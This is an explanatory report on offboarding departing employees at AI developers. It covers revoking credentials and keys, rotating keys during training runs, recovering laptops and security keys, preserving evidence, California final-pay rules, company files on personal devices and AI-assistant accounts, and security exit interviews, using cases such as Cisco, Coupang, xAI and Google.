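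A developer may have to search for an agent's credentials. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and users write the connection details into configuration files. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files. It advises companies that plan to use agents widely to establish which non-human accounts exist, who owns them and what they can reach. A developer could require a named owner for every agent and service account, and have the HR system alert IT when an owner resigns.

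Google Cloud warns that administrators can't invalidate a service account's access tokens the way they can a user's, and that limits on user session length don't apply to service accounts. If a departing employee may have copied one of these tokens, IT has to deal with both the short-lived token and the key file behind it. Disabling the service account would also interrupt every job that depends on it.

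### Cisco, Coupang and xAI

Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh resigned from the network company Cisco in about April 2018. On September 24, he accessed Cisco's systems on AWS and ran code that deleted 456 virtual machines (simulated computers) behind its WebEx Teams meeting service. More than 16,000 accounts stopped working for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded more than $1 million to customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco’s Network*. Ramesh admitted accessing the systems and deleting the machines in a plea agreement and received a two-year prison sentence.

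The department doesn't explain how he got in. ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack* reports that he used his AWS key. If so, he could have got in even if Cisco had closed all his accounts at its identity provider.

The breach that the South Korean online retailer Coupang disclosed in November 2025 shows what can happen when a company doesn't rotate a shared secret. Coupang's login system issued customers electronic passes and used a signing key to mark them as genuine. A government-led investigation reported in February 2026 that an engineer who had worked on this system took a signing key while he was employed there. He left in November 2024 (Claims Journal, 2026). He then forged passes, tested them, and began the main attack on April 14, 2025 (Biometric Update, *South Korea publishes investigation results into Coupang data breach*).

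Disabling the former employee's account would have made no difference, because he could use the signing key to pose as Coupang's customers. Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Data Leak of Around 33.67 Million Records* reports that investigators found the company should have replaced the key when the person in charge of it left, but lacked adequate procedures for doing so. They also found that Coupang's servers failed to check whether an access pass came from a proper login. A current developer was storing a signing key on a laptop at the time, against company rules.

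The investigators counted about 33.7 million customers' records in the leak, and the privacy regulator later put the number of people affected at about 37.5 million, according to South China Morning Post's *South Korea hits Coupang with record US$409 million fine for data breach* (2026). Coupang said the former employee kept data from only about 3,000 accounts and later deleted it, and that the company had no evidence that anyone else had seen it. The investigators found code for sending the data to a server abroad but no records showing whether he used it.

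In June 2026 the regulator fined Coupang 624.7 billion won ($409 million), about two-thirds of it for the leak and the rest for collecting data without consent. The regulator's chairperson blamed basic management failures and said the company's data protection had not kept up with its rapid growth (Eom and Kang, 2026, *South Korea fines Coupang record $409 million for data breach*). Coupang said the decision did not fully reflect its efforts to prevent further harm, and that it hoped legal proceedings would establish the facts.

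The AI company xAI had a similar weakness in 2025, although the reported case didn't involve a departing employee. A member of its technical staff had published a key on GitHub by mistake. GitGuardian alerted the employee on March 2, then wrote to xAI's security team on April 30 because the key still worked, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported. The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, including unreleased versions of xAI's Grok and models that appeared to use data from SpaceX and Tesla. The GitHub page came down within hours of the second warning. Anyone who had already copied the key could have kept using it until xAI cancelled it, and KrebsOnSecurity didn't report when that happened.

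On July 13, Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, accidentally published another xAI key, which gave access to more than four dozen models, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *DOGE Denizen Marko Elez Leaked API Key for xAI* (2025).

The March 2 warning went to an individual, and the company's security team heard nothing from GitGuardian for two months. A similar warning about a departed employee's key might go to a closed mailbox, or to someone with no authority to act on it. Developers can reduce this risk by registering keys to a team address and monitoring departed employees' mailboxes for a while.

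### How long leaked keys stay valid

No public study seems to measure how long staff members' own keys keep working after they leave. The closest evidence is about keys that their owners exposed publicly, which gave the owners a strong reason to revoke them.

In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that it had found in public code and confirmed as valid in 2022. It reported that more than 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. GitGuardian sells detection and clean-up tools, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure. The sample also covers all of public GitHub, including students' projects and abandoned experiments, so a well-run AI developer may do much better.

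Demir and fellow academics found 1,748 working keys on public websites, including 181 for OpenAI's services. The keys had been exposed for 12 months on average. That average covers only keys that were still valid in September 2025. Leaving out keys that were cancelled quickly makes owners look slower to act than they are, but the average also excludes the time the remaining keys stayed exposed after that date.

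Within two weeks of the researchers warning the owners, the number of keys on display had fallen by 50%, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After 172 days, 660 still worked, or 56% of the original number. Many owners had taken the key off the page without cancelling it, so anyone with an old copy could still use it. IT can easily make the same mistake at offboarding by recovering a laptop with a key on it but not cancelling the key.

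GitGuardian says companies don't rotate keys because they fear breaking the systems that use them. Demir and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason, along with two others: owners may think removing a key is enough, or the key may no longer matter. The fear is reasonable at an AI developer, because a training run may depend on the key.

### Rotating a key during a training run

A large training run can last for weeks, reading data from storage and saving checkpoints throughout, often with a credential that it loaded at the start. If IT cancels that credential, the next read or save fails. Suppose a run on 10,000 chips saves a checkpoint every two hours and crashes just before the next one. The developer loses nearly 20,000 chip-hours, plus restart time. The loss could be worse if the program keeps running after saves fail, because a later fault would then wipe out everything since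 the last good checkpoint.

IT can usually avoid this by rotating the key in stages:

1. Find every job that uses the key. Google Cloud's *Migrate from service account keys* recommends combining records of a key's use with information about which team owns each project.
2. On the day of departure, restrict the old key so that it works only from inside the cluster and only on the folders that the run needs.
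3. Create a second key alongside the first. Google allows up to ten for each service account, according to iCompaas.
4. Save a checkpoint, pause the run and restart it with the new key.
5. Disable the old key, watch for errors, and delete it once nothing fails. Disabling comes first because IT can reverse it.

The restriction on the day of departure provides most of the protection. The old key remains valid for perhaps another day or two, but a leaver can't use it from home as long as IT has also closed their other routes into the cluster.

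Shared roles need similar care. On AWS, the standard command for revoking a role's sessions affects everyone using the role, so removing one leaver can stop a colleague's training job. AWS also describes rules that block only a particular user's sessions.

A developer can make most of this unnecessary by starting long runs under a service account and having the runs collect new short-lived credentials automatically. The person who launched a run can then leave without anyone having to change the run. AWS said it raised the maximum length of a role session to 12 hours to help with longer jobs, but a run that lasts for weeks still has to renew its credentials many times.

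If a dismissed employee may have a key that can read finished weights from anywhere on the internet, and IT can't restrict it, the developer should cancel the key immediately rather than in stages, and accept the lost hours of training.

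## Recovering laptops, security keys and other hardware

If a departing employee never returns a laptop, the company may lose a few thousand dollars, or someone may gain access to the training cluster. The risk depends on which credentials on the laptop still work, what files it holds and whether IT has locked it.

### What a retained laptop can do

| State of the laptop | What the leaver can do |
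|---|---|
| Credentials still work | Read the files on it and reach whatever the credentials open |
| Credentials cancelled, laptop not locked | Read and copy the files on it |
| Laptop locked remotely | Very little, unless they copied the files earlier |
| Laptop wiped remotely | Perhaps reuse the hardware, but not read the files |

Disabling someone's company account doesn't necessarily lock their laptop. Most laptops accept the most recent password without contacting the company, so that people can work offline, which means a leaver can still log in at home. A researcher's laptop may hold code, notes on failed experiments, samples of training data and static keys, even at a developer that follows RAND's advice to keep weights on servers.

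A laptop can also be a credential itself. Google required each device to identify itself before joining the company network, according to a 2025 US Department of Justice indictment. A company with such a system should remove a leaver's laptop from the list of trusted devices as well as disabling the account. Apple alleges that a work laptop Chang Liu kept when he left for OpenAI could still access internal files, according to The News International's *3 things former engineer 'took' From Apple, per OpenAI lawsuit* (2026). Washenko (2026) reports in *Apple adds more allegations to its trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI* that Apple has since cited the laptop as proof that he used those files.

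### Finding out who has what

IT can only ask for equipment it knows about. The US tax agency, the IRS, had issued more than 32,000 devices to about 22,000 employees who left between April and July 2025. According to MeriTalk (2026), a government watchdog found that the agency's records still listed 1,308 of these devices, or 4%, as unreturned that November. The IRS later located 714, more than half. Some managers had collected equipment but never passed it to IT, and some IT staff had received equipment without updating the records.

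By April 2026 the agency still could not find 594 devices, worth $274,822. It showed that the former employees had not used its network since leaving, but nobody had cleared the devices' storage, which could contain taxpayers' data. At the same rate, an AI developer that loses 200 people a year would fail to recover about five devices.

The US nuclear regulator had similar problems on a smaller scale. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Information Technology Asset Management* reports that three employees left with four laptops and that equipment was not where the inventory listed it. Contractors need the same checks as employees. *Former Contractor Employees Retained Access to IRS Facilities, Systems, and Equipment* (2024) is an earlier audit of the tax agency, where 6,838 contractor staff stopped work in a single year.

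Some equipment is especially likely to be missing from the inventory:

- **Second laptops.** An employee gets a replacement and keeps the old machine to finish moving files.
- **Test machines.** A team buys a workstation on a company card, and someone takes it home.
- **External drives.** They cost too little for anyone to record, but one drive can hold a dataset or a model.
- **Prototypes.** An engineering team may track its unreleased chips and devices on its own list, or not at all. Apple alleges that employees brought prototypes to job interviews at OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *Apple sues OpenAI for stealing hardware designs*.

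IT can find many devices missing from the inventory by checking it against expense claims, laboratory sign-out sheets and the list of machines the person has logged in from. Privately owned devices need separate treatment because the company has no right to simply collect them.

### Return, receipt and escalation

A workable procedure runs as follows:

1. A week before the last day, IT sends the leaver and their manager a list of the equipment and asks for corrections.
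2. The leaver hands everything over in person, or packs it in a box that the company has sent with a prepaid, tracked label.
3. Whoever accepts the equipment gives the leaver a receipt with the serial numbers, date and condition, and updates the inventory immediately. The receipt protects an honest leaver if the company later loses the device.
4. If a device is late, IT locks it remotely. For someone who had access to weights or unreleased code, IT should lock it when their work ends, even if a courier is due the next day.
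5. The company telephones, then sends a written demand with a deadline, then a lawyer's letter. If these fail, it can sue or go to the police.

The company should record each attempt to recover equipment. When the IRS reported its 594 missing devices as stolen, the watchdog's investigators would not open a case without proof that managers had tried to contact the former employees. The IRS also had no deadline for returning equipment. In advice published by ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, one contributor described filing a police report after calls and demand letters failed.

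A remote lock works only if the company installed management software beforehand and the laptop connects to the internet. A leaver can avoid the lock by keeping the laptop offline. Encrypted storage protects the files from a thief, but not from a leaver who knows the password.

According to the indictment, Linwei Ding, a software engineer who worked on Google's AI data centres, resigned on December 26, 2023. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a startup's chief executive. It suspended his network access and remotely locked his laptop, and on January 4 its security staff collected the laptop and a mobile device from his home. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7.

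Google recovered its hardware from Ding, a former engineer, in time, but not the more than 1,000 files he had uploaded to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. In December 2023 he also downloaded the stolen material to his own computer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

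### Security keys and synced credentials

A security key costs a few tens of dollars, and a company loses little if a departing staff member keeps one that IT has deregistered. The key contains a secret, and when someone registers the key with a service, the service stores a matching public code. At login, the service sends a random challenge, the key signs it with the secret, and the service checks the signature against the code. Deregistering the key deletes the code, so the service no longer accepts the key's signature.

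NIST defines invalidation as removing the link between a login device and an account. Its guidelines require prompt invalidation once a user is no longer eligible for access. They recommend but do not require retrieving the device, and only if it contains personal information.

Collecting a security key without deregistering it is risky, because people often have a spare. NIST recommends encouraging users to keep at least two ways of logging in, in case they lose one. A departing employee could hand in one key and use the other on any service where their account still works. IT should deregister every key on each account's list and cancel any printed recovery codes.

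Passkeys use the same login method as security keys, but a phone or computer stores the secret. Many can sync through a cloud account to the owner's other devices. If a researcher created a passkey on a work laptop and synced it to a personal account, a working copy stays on their phone after they return the laptop. The company can't delete that copy, so it has to remove the passkey from each service that accepts it. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* notes that central revocation is difficult because each service has its own key, and recommends single sign-on to reduce the number of keys. Some passkey systems also let users share keys, so a copy may be on someone else's device.

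Preventing syncing from the start is easier. For US federal staff, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require agency-controlled cloud accounts and management software that stops keys from syncing to unauthorised devices. A private developer can adopt the same rules. It can also refuse any passkey whose registration data marks it as capable of syncing.

### Wiping a laptop or keeping the evidence

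IT usually wants to wipe a returned laptop quickly so that a new employee can use it and its data can't leak. But the laptop may contain the only record of which drives someone plugged in or which files they deleted, and the company may not need that record until much later. Apple sued Di Liu seven months after he left, and Coupang disclosed its breach a year after the engineer left.

A forensic image lets a company keep the evidence and reuse the machine. Traditionally, an examiner connects the drive through a device that blocks changes to it, copies everything, and calculates a hash of both the original and the copy. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different one. If the two hashes match, the copy is exact, and another examiner can repeat the check years later.

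Many recent laptops encrypt their storage with a key that never leaves a chip inside the machine, so an examiner may have to unlock the laptop and copy the files while it is running, which captures less deleted material. The company should make sure it has a recovery key before the person leaves. Managers should not look through a returned laptop, because even switching it on changes some records.

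The examiner also needs a chain of custody, which is a log of everyone who has held the device, with dates, reasons and places of storage. The log starts with the return receipt. If the laptop then sits for two weeks in an unlocked cupboard, the leaver's lawyers can argue that someone else put the files on it.

In US federal courts, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it loses irreplaceable electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, the court can order measures to repair the harm. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavorable to the company, or decide the case against it. The duty also covers claims by the departing employee. A developer that dismisses a researcher who has complained about safety or discrimination should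 expect a possible lawsuit and keep the laptop, even if it doesn't suspect theft.

No standard sets a retention period for returned laptops. A developer could use this rule:

| Risk | Which leavers | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No access to weights or unreleased training code, and nothing unusual in the logs | The laptop, unwiped, for 30 days |
| Elevated | Access to weights or unreleased training code, or a move to a competitor | The laptop for 30 days, and a forensic image for 18 months |
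| High | Signs of copying, a late or damaged device, or a likely lawsuit | The laptop and an image until the legal department releases them in writing |

The 30 days give the security team time to finish reviewing the logs. Eighteen months would have covered the delays in the Di Liu and Coupang cases, though it is a compromise. Under US federal law, a company generally has three years to sue over stolen trade secrets from when it discovered, or should have discovered, the theft.

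Suppose 200 people leave in a year, and 150 are ordinary risks, 45 elevated and five high. A $3,000 laptop with a three-year life costs about $83 for each month it sits idle. If imaging a laptop costs $500 in staff time and storing the image costs $10 a month, the ordinary exits cost about $12,500 and the elevated ones $34,000. The five high-risk exits add $40,000, because each takes a laptop out of use and requires a $5,000 outside examination. The total is about $87,000 on these assumed prices, which is small compared with the value of a training recipe.

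The images contain company code, live keys that IT may have missed, and often the leaver's private messages. A thief who broke into the archive would get the data from many laptops at once. Privacy laws in Europe and California also limit how long a company can keep personal data without a reason. The company should encrypt the images, restrict who can open them, and delete them on schedule unless a legal dispute requires otherwise.

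### Final pay in California

Employers in California can't hold back a departing employee's final pay until the laptop is returned, according to CalChamber's *Can I hold an employee's final paycheck*, an advice page from the state's chamber of commerce. An employer that dismisses someone must pay all wages, including unused vacation, immediately. If an employee resigns with at least 72 hours' notice, the employer must pay them on their last day. If they give less notice, it must pay them within 72 hours of quitting.

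An employer that wilfully delays a departing employee's final pay owes a further day's wages for each day of delay, including weekends, up to 30 days, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Waiting time penalty*. A researcher on $260,000 a year earns $1,000 a working day, so withholding their pay could cost the employer $10,000 after ten days and $30,000 after 30 days, ten times the price of a $3,000 laptop. A genuine dispute about whether the wages are due prevents the penalty, but the state doesn't accept an employee's unpaid debt to the company as an excuse.

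Deducting the price of the laptop from wages is also risky. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Deductions*, employers have to bear losses from accidents and simple negligence. State wage orders appear to allow deductions for losses caused by an employee's dishonesty, wilful act or gross negligence, but the employer would have to prove that cause, and the department warns that even then the deduction may break the law.

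Written consent may not allow a California employer to deduct the cost of unreturned hardware from an employee's final wages. The law firm Seyfarth's guide *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) describes a wage-order rule that allows deductions for unreturned tools and equipment if the employee agreed in writing beforehand. The 2024 edition cites a 2008 opinion from the state labour agency that employers can't make deductions from final wages even with consent. Seyfarth thinks that opinion may conflict with a court decision, but still advises caution.

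The safest course is to pay the employee in full and try to recover the laptop separately. CalChamber suggests having employees sign for equipment when they receive it, and going to small claims court if they don't return it. An employer can also make severance pay conditional on the return of equipment, provided the employee isn't already entitled to the money.

### Remote staff and people abroad

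Someone who works from home may learn of their dismissal in a video call, with the laptop in front of them. IT should lock the machine during the call, and the company should afterwards contact the person through a personal phone number or address, since they can no longer read company email. In California, final pay is still due that day. Lawyers quoted by SHRM, an association of HR professionals, suggest sending a cheque by messenger or overnight delivery, with an extra day's pay if it may arrive late.

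Recovering equipment from abroad takes longer. A courier may need customs papers, airlines restrict damaged batteries, and export rules may apply to the technical files on the machine. A local office or a hired IT firm can often collect the laptop and store it securely without sending it across a border. The rules on deducting the cost of unreturned equipment from pay also vary by country. UK law, for example, generally allows a deduction if the contract provides for it or the worker agreed in writing beforehand.

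The company should check where the laptop is before sending anyone to collect it. The laptop's most recent network connection is usually better evidence than building entry records, which may be misleading. According to the indictment of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office on three days in December 2023 when Ding was in China.

If recovering a device would cost more than it is worth, a company can wipe it remotely and write it off. FedScoop reported that in 2025 USAID, the US foreign aid agency, told departing staff in the United States that they didn't have to return their laptops and phones, because it would wipe them remotely and record them as disposed of, as it was already wiping some devices abroad. Writing off a device this way makes sense for an ordinary laptop with nothing in dispute. If the developer suspects theft, it should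 lock the laptop instead and pay to get it back, because a remote wipe would destroy the evidence.

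## Company material on personal devices and cloud accounts

A researcher can return all her company equipment and still have company files on her own phone and in her own cloud accounts. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, uploaded files to a private account to steal them. Many other people probably upload or save company files by accident, because they used whichever app was open or because a setting copied the files automatically.

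### How the files get there

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer adds her work email to her own phone, which stores the attachments she opens. She signs in to her work laptop with her personal Apple account, and the laptop starts copying its desktop and documents folders to her personal iCloud storage. She puts a half-finished script in a private GitHub repository to test it at home. When a training run fails on a Sunday, her team discusses it and shares screenshots in a WhatsApp group. Her notes app copies her meeting notes to every device she owns. After two years, she has company material in five places but may remember only two of them.

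Personal accounts with AI assistants are also easy to overlook. If an employee pastes 300 lines of training code into a personal ChatGPT account to find a bug, the conversation stays there until the employee deletes it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise* describes a setting that stops people from connecting company Gmail and Slack accounts to Claude accounts outside the company's workspace. If the company leaves it off, a personal Claude account may be able to read company email without anyone pasting it in.

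Company code in a researcher's personal AI assistant account is an extra concern for an AI developer, because the assistant may belong to a competitor. Users of personal Claude accounts can let Anthropic train its models on their chats. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic may then keep those chats in de-identified form for up to five years, and deleting a chat doesn't remove it from models already trained. Removing the researcher's name from a chat would still leave the company's code in it.

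### Stopping it beforehand

Prevention spares the company from relying on a leaver's memory and honesty, but each method leaves something to clean up:

| Route | Prevention | What may remain at exit |
|---|---|---|
| Email on a private phone | A managed work profile | Screenshots and photos |
| Private cloud sync on a work laptop | A setting that blocks personal accounts from syncing | Files that synced before the block |
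| Private code repositories | A rule that work code stays in company accounts | Copies on home computers |
| Chat and notes apps | Company apps that work well on a phone | Old group chats and notes |
| Personal AI accounts | A company AI account, with others blocked | Chats from phones and home computers |

A company can use a proxy, a server that its web traffic passes through, to block personal Claude accounts. The proxy adds a line to each request listing the organisations whose accounts the company allows, and Anthropic refuses requests from other accounts. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* states that networks without the setting are unaffected, so a researcher can still open her personal account on her phone's mobile connection. Microsoft's *Configure Custom Headers* (2026) lists similar controls for ChatGPT and Dropbox.

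The proxy has to decrypt a request before it can add the line, which raises a privacy problem. In *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2017), the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, thought that monitoring everything staff do online would be disproportionate and suggested exempting private webmail, banking and health sites from decryption. A developer can limit decryption to the few services it wants to restrict.

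The working party gave prevention much more weight than detection. It recommended that software scanning outgoing email warn the sender before a suspicious message goes out, so that they can cancel it. This helps prevent accidents but does little to stop someone who means to take files. Blocking also works better if the company's own tools are good. A researcher has a reason to use her phone if the AI assistant on it is much better than the approved one.

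### What a selective wipe can reach

Companies can manage phones with software that remotely installs apps, changes settings and deletes data. On an employee's own Android phone, the software usually creates a work profile, a separate storage area with its own copies of apps such as email and calendar. iPhones can similarly separate company-managed apps from everything else.

When the employee leaves, IT sends a command to remove the company's part. The phone carries it out the next time it connects, deleting the managed apps, their accounts and the data inside them. Family photos and private messages stay. The wipe doesn't reach:

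- a photo of a whiteboard in the personal photo library
- an attachment that the leaver saved to a private app
- a WhatsApp conversation about work
- copies in the phone's private backup or on another device
- a phone that stays offline

IT can prevent some of these copies by blocking transfers from work apps to personal ones, but it shouldn't search the rest of the phone for others. The working party said employers may not, in principle, access parts of a private device that are presumably for private use, such as the photo folder. The company therefore has to rely on the leaver to delete the whiteboard photo. Erasing the whole phone would remove it, but would also destroy her family photos and any evidence on the phone.

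### A clean-up protocol

No official standard sets out a detailed procedure for personal accounts. A workable one, for an ordinary exit, is:

1. **List.** A week before the last day, the leaver names the personal devices and accounts that hold company material. A checklist of the routes above helps, because few people think of their notes app. The company asks for the names of services, never for passwords.
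2. **Pause.** The leaver turns off syncing and automatic deletion for the material, and deletes nothing yet. Security checks whether the logs show unexplained uploads, and legal decides whether anyone needs to preserve evidence.
3. **Identify.** The leaver separates company files from private ones. Legal settles doubtful cases, such as notes for a paper that she began before she joined.
4. **Copy.** The leaver transfers the company's files to a folder it controls, with their original dates if possible. For a code repository she transfers the full history of changes. A colleague confirms that everything opens.
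5. **Delete.** The company confirms in writing what she should delete. She removes it from the account, the trash folder, backups and other synced devices.
6. **Verify.** Someone other than her manager compares the original list with the files received and her account of what she deleted, then follows up any gaps.

Syncing should be paused before files are deleted, because deleting a file from a synced folder can also delete it from the work laptop. Deleting a shared document can remove it for the whole team. Colleagues should not copy files from the leaver's iCloud themselves. Such copying was an issue in Chang Liu's departure from Apple.

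The final check is weak because an empty folder doesn't prove that no other copy exists, and the company usually can't look for one. It can check its own systems, for example by searching its shared drives for documents still shared with the leaver's private email address.

### Why deletion comes late

Telling a departing employee to delete all company material immediately can destroy the only copy of some work and badly hurt one who is honest.

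Suppose the company's logs show 2,000 files going to the researcher's iCloud account one evening in March. If she has deleted nothing, the account's records may show that she turned on syncing that evening and never opened the files anywhere else. If she deletes the files on her last day, the company still has its log of the upload, but she has lost the records that best explain it. The deletion may also look like an attempt to hide something. In a US lawsuit, the duty to preserve evidence applies to her as well as to the company, and an instruction from HR to delete the files may not fully protect her.

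Hasty deletion can also leave company material behind. Users can't recover a deleted ChatGPT conversation, even through OpenAI's support staff, and OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days. But files saved separately from the conversation stay in the account. A departing employee could therefore lose the record of why she uploaded some code while the code remains in her account.

Waiting to delete the files is also risky, because the leaver may be about to start work at a competitor with them still in her account. In an ordinary exit, the company can finish copying and deleting them before her last day. If a dispute looks likely, both sides' lawyers can agree to have an outsider keep a sealed copy while she deletes hers.

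### When to pay for a neutral examiner

A neutral examiner is a forensic specialist whom both sides accept. The examiner copies the account or device, searches the copy for company material, and lets the leaver's lawyer remove private items from the results before the company sees them. Afterwards the examiner deletes the company's files from the leaver's account and reports what was there.

Hashes, the short codes used to check forensic images, make part of the search fairly private. The company supplies the hashes of its sensitive files, and the examiner looks for matching hashes in the account. This finds renamed copies but not edited ones, so the examiner also needs to search for distinctive file names and phrases, which brings up more private material.

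At the $5,000 per examination assumed earlier, examining all 200 leavers would cost $1 million a year, against $25,000 for the five high-risk ones. The expense isn't justified for a few work emails on a phone, but it makes sense if the logs show signs of copying of weights or training code, if company and private files are thoroughly mixed, or if neither side trusts the other to do the deletion.

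### Limits on looking inside private accounts

A departing employee can agree to an inspection, as former xAI engineer Xuechen Li did with his accounts. A careful agreement names the accounts, the material the company may look for, who will look and when their access ends. How much legal protection that consent gives the company depends on where the employee works.

**US federal law.** If a returned laptop is still logged in to the leaver's Gmail, a manager who opens the inbox may commit a crime, even though the company owns the laptop. The Stored Communications Act (in the U.S. Code as *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*) forbids intentionally accessing a communications service without authorisation and thereby obtaining stored messages. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the purpose was commercial advantage, which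 might describe a company searching for its trade secrets.

The Act lets users authorise access to their own messages. It also lets the service provider authorise access, so a company can generally read email on a system it runs. According to the Justice Department's *Unlawful Access to Stored Communications*, protected storage covers messages on their way to the recipient and copies kept for backup. Courts have disagreed about opened emails left in a webmail account, so a cautious company will treat them as protected.

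The company also cannot get messages from a leaver's personal Google account just by asking Google. The Stored Communications Act bars public providers from disclosing the contents of messages except in listed cases, such as when the sender or a recipient consents, and a private lawsuit is not one of them. In a civil dispute, the leaver's own copy may be the only one the company can get, which is another reason not to have it deleted early.

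California Labor Code section 980 defines "social media" to include email, text messages and online accounts generally. *AB 1844* (2012), which created the section, bars employers from asking employees to give up a login for a personal account, open the account in front of the employer, or divulge its contents. A routine request to share a screen and show an empty private cloud folder could therefore break the law. Asking for the company's own files back is safer, though the section doesn't define the line between personal content and company property.

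An employer investigating alleged misconduct can ask for personal content that it reasonably believes is relevant, but can use it only for the investigation or a related proceeding. This exception covers the content and does not permit the employer to ask for the password. The leaver can instead download the relevant material and give it to a neutral examiner. Employers can still ask for the password to a company laptop or phone. The section protects employees and job applicants but does not mention former employees, so its effect after an employee's last day is less clear.

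Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be "freely given", and employers seldom meet that test. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explain that staff usually can't refuse an employer without fearing the consequences, so their consent is valid only in exceptional cases, when refusing would do them no harm at all. A departing employee waiting for a reference or severance pay is unlikely to meet that condition.

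A consent form that helps a company in San Francisco may therefore be of little use in its Paris office. There, the company would usually rely on its legitimate interest in protecting its secrets. Under the working party's opinion, an employer relying on this ground must show that the inspection is necessary and proportionate, use the least intrusive method, and tell the employee what it is doing. Asking a departing employee to return a named file is much easier to justify than searching a whole account.

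### AI-assistant histories and the Dorsia suit

In November 2026, Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, sued a former senior engineer in New York state court. According to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*, Dorsia alleges that he used a company-paid Claude account to plan his move to Rumor, a rival startup, and ignored the chatbot's warnings that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information with him. These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit that is only weeks old.

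File logs can show that someone copied a folder, but rarely why. A conversation with an AI assistant may contain the person's plans in their own words, as Dorsia alleges here. It could also help an honest leaver who asked how to return everything properly. Chat histories therefore belong on the exit checklist, both because company material collects in them and because they may be evidence.

The Primary Owner a company chooses for its Claude business plan can export staff conversations and uploaded files, according to Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* But users can delete their own chats, and Anthropic erases deleted chats from its storage within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* A company that expects a dispute should export the history before the departing employee has a reason to delete it.

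When a company removes a leaver's Claude account, colleagues lose access to the leaver's chats, including shared ones, and to private projects, according to Anthropic's *What happens to a user's data when they are removed*. Removal doesn't delete this data, and the Primary Owner's exports still include it. Anthropic tells companies that want permanent deletion to export any copy they need first. On ChatGPT's business plans, access also ends immediately, but OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace* says that projects pass to a workspace owner without the leaver's conversations. A manager who needs those conversations should ask for them during the notice period.

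Paying for an account doesn't necessarily give the company control of it. If a researcher expenses a personal subscription, there may be no Primary Owner and no company export, and the limits on private accounts may apply. A company that sets up Claude Enterprise can claim personal accounts opened with its email addresses, but not those opened with private ones. Anthropic's *Respond to an Enterprise domain claim on your Claude account* warns that users have at least 30 days to make a choice, and that if they miss the deadline, the account is closed and its data deleted. A former employee who no longer reads company email could easily miss the notice, so the company should check for leavers in a dispute before making the claim.

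A history can contain questions about illness, job offers or a manager's misconduct, even if the company may lawfully export it. The working party warned that heavy monitoring can make staff less willing to report wrongdoing. A developer can limit the harm by having its legal team search the export only for specific projects and dates, and by keeping the leaver's manager out of the search.

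## The exit interview and the limits on what it may demand

A company can't inspect most of a departing employee's private accounts, so it has to ask her what is in them. It usually asks at an exit interview, which is also its last easy chance to explain which duties continue after she leaves. Some companies have also used the interview to demand new promises.

### Why HR and security should ask separately

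HR departments hold exit interviews to find out why people leave, so they can fix problems with managers or pay. A security interview establishes what company material the person still has and what information she must keep confidential. *Lessons from the Levandowski Case*, an article on the intellectual property site IPWatchdog, criticizes companies for leaving the whole interview to HR and so never using it to assess risk.

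Combining the feedback interview and the security debrief in one meeting works badly. An employee who thinks her complaints will end up in a security file will keep them to herself, especially if she is leaving over a safety concern. A reader commenting under the IPWatchdog article warns that an interview that favors the company's interests even more will lose much of its value. Different people should therefore hold the two meetings, and each should explain at the start who will see the notes.

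IPWatchdog recommends that the security interviewer ask about discontent because an engineer whose proposal the company rejected may believe she is free to build it elsewhere. That concern is reasonable, but the interviewer can ask about unused ideas directly, without asking why she is leaving.

### What to cover in the security interview

The best time is a few days before the last day, after security has reviewed the logs and while there is still time to fix problems. Someone from security or legal leads the meeting, with a project list from the manager. The interviewer should:

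1. name the projects that remain confidential, and say which parts of them
2. hand over a copy of the confidentiality agreement that the leaver signed when she joined, which she may not have read since
3. go through the personal devices and accounts that may hold company material
4. ask which keys, agents and scheduled jobs she set up
5. ask about unfinished work with outsiders, such as a paper under review or a shared code repository
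6. ask how she will do the new job without using confidential information, if she is willing to discuss it
7. give her a contact for later questions.

A contact for departing staff matters because difficult questions often come up after they have left. Three months into a new job, a researcher may want to know whether she can mention a failed experiment in a talk. If her only contact was a manager who has also left, she will have to guess. A shared address in the legal department, with a promise to answer within a week, solves this with little effort.

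### Specific and generic reminders

Many companies remind leavers of their duties in general terms:

> You must continue to protect all confidential and proprietary information after your employment ends.

A specific reminder for the same researcher might read:

> You worked on Project Heron. Our method for filtering its training data, the results of the failed runs in March and April, and the release date are confidential. The two papers we published are not, and neither is your general skill in training models. You may still discuss your pay and working conditions, and report concerns to a government agency.

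The generic reminder leaves the researcher to work out what counts as confidential. With the specific one, she knows that the failed runs count. She also knows what she is free to use, which makes the restrictions easier to accept. No study seems to have tested whether specific reminders prevent leaks, but each takes a manager perhaps half an hour to write, or 100 hours a year for 200 leavers.

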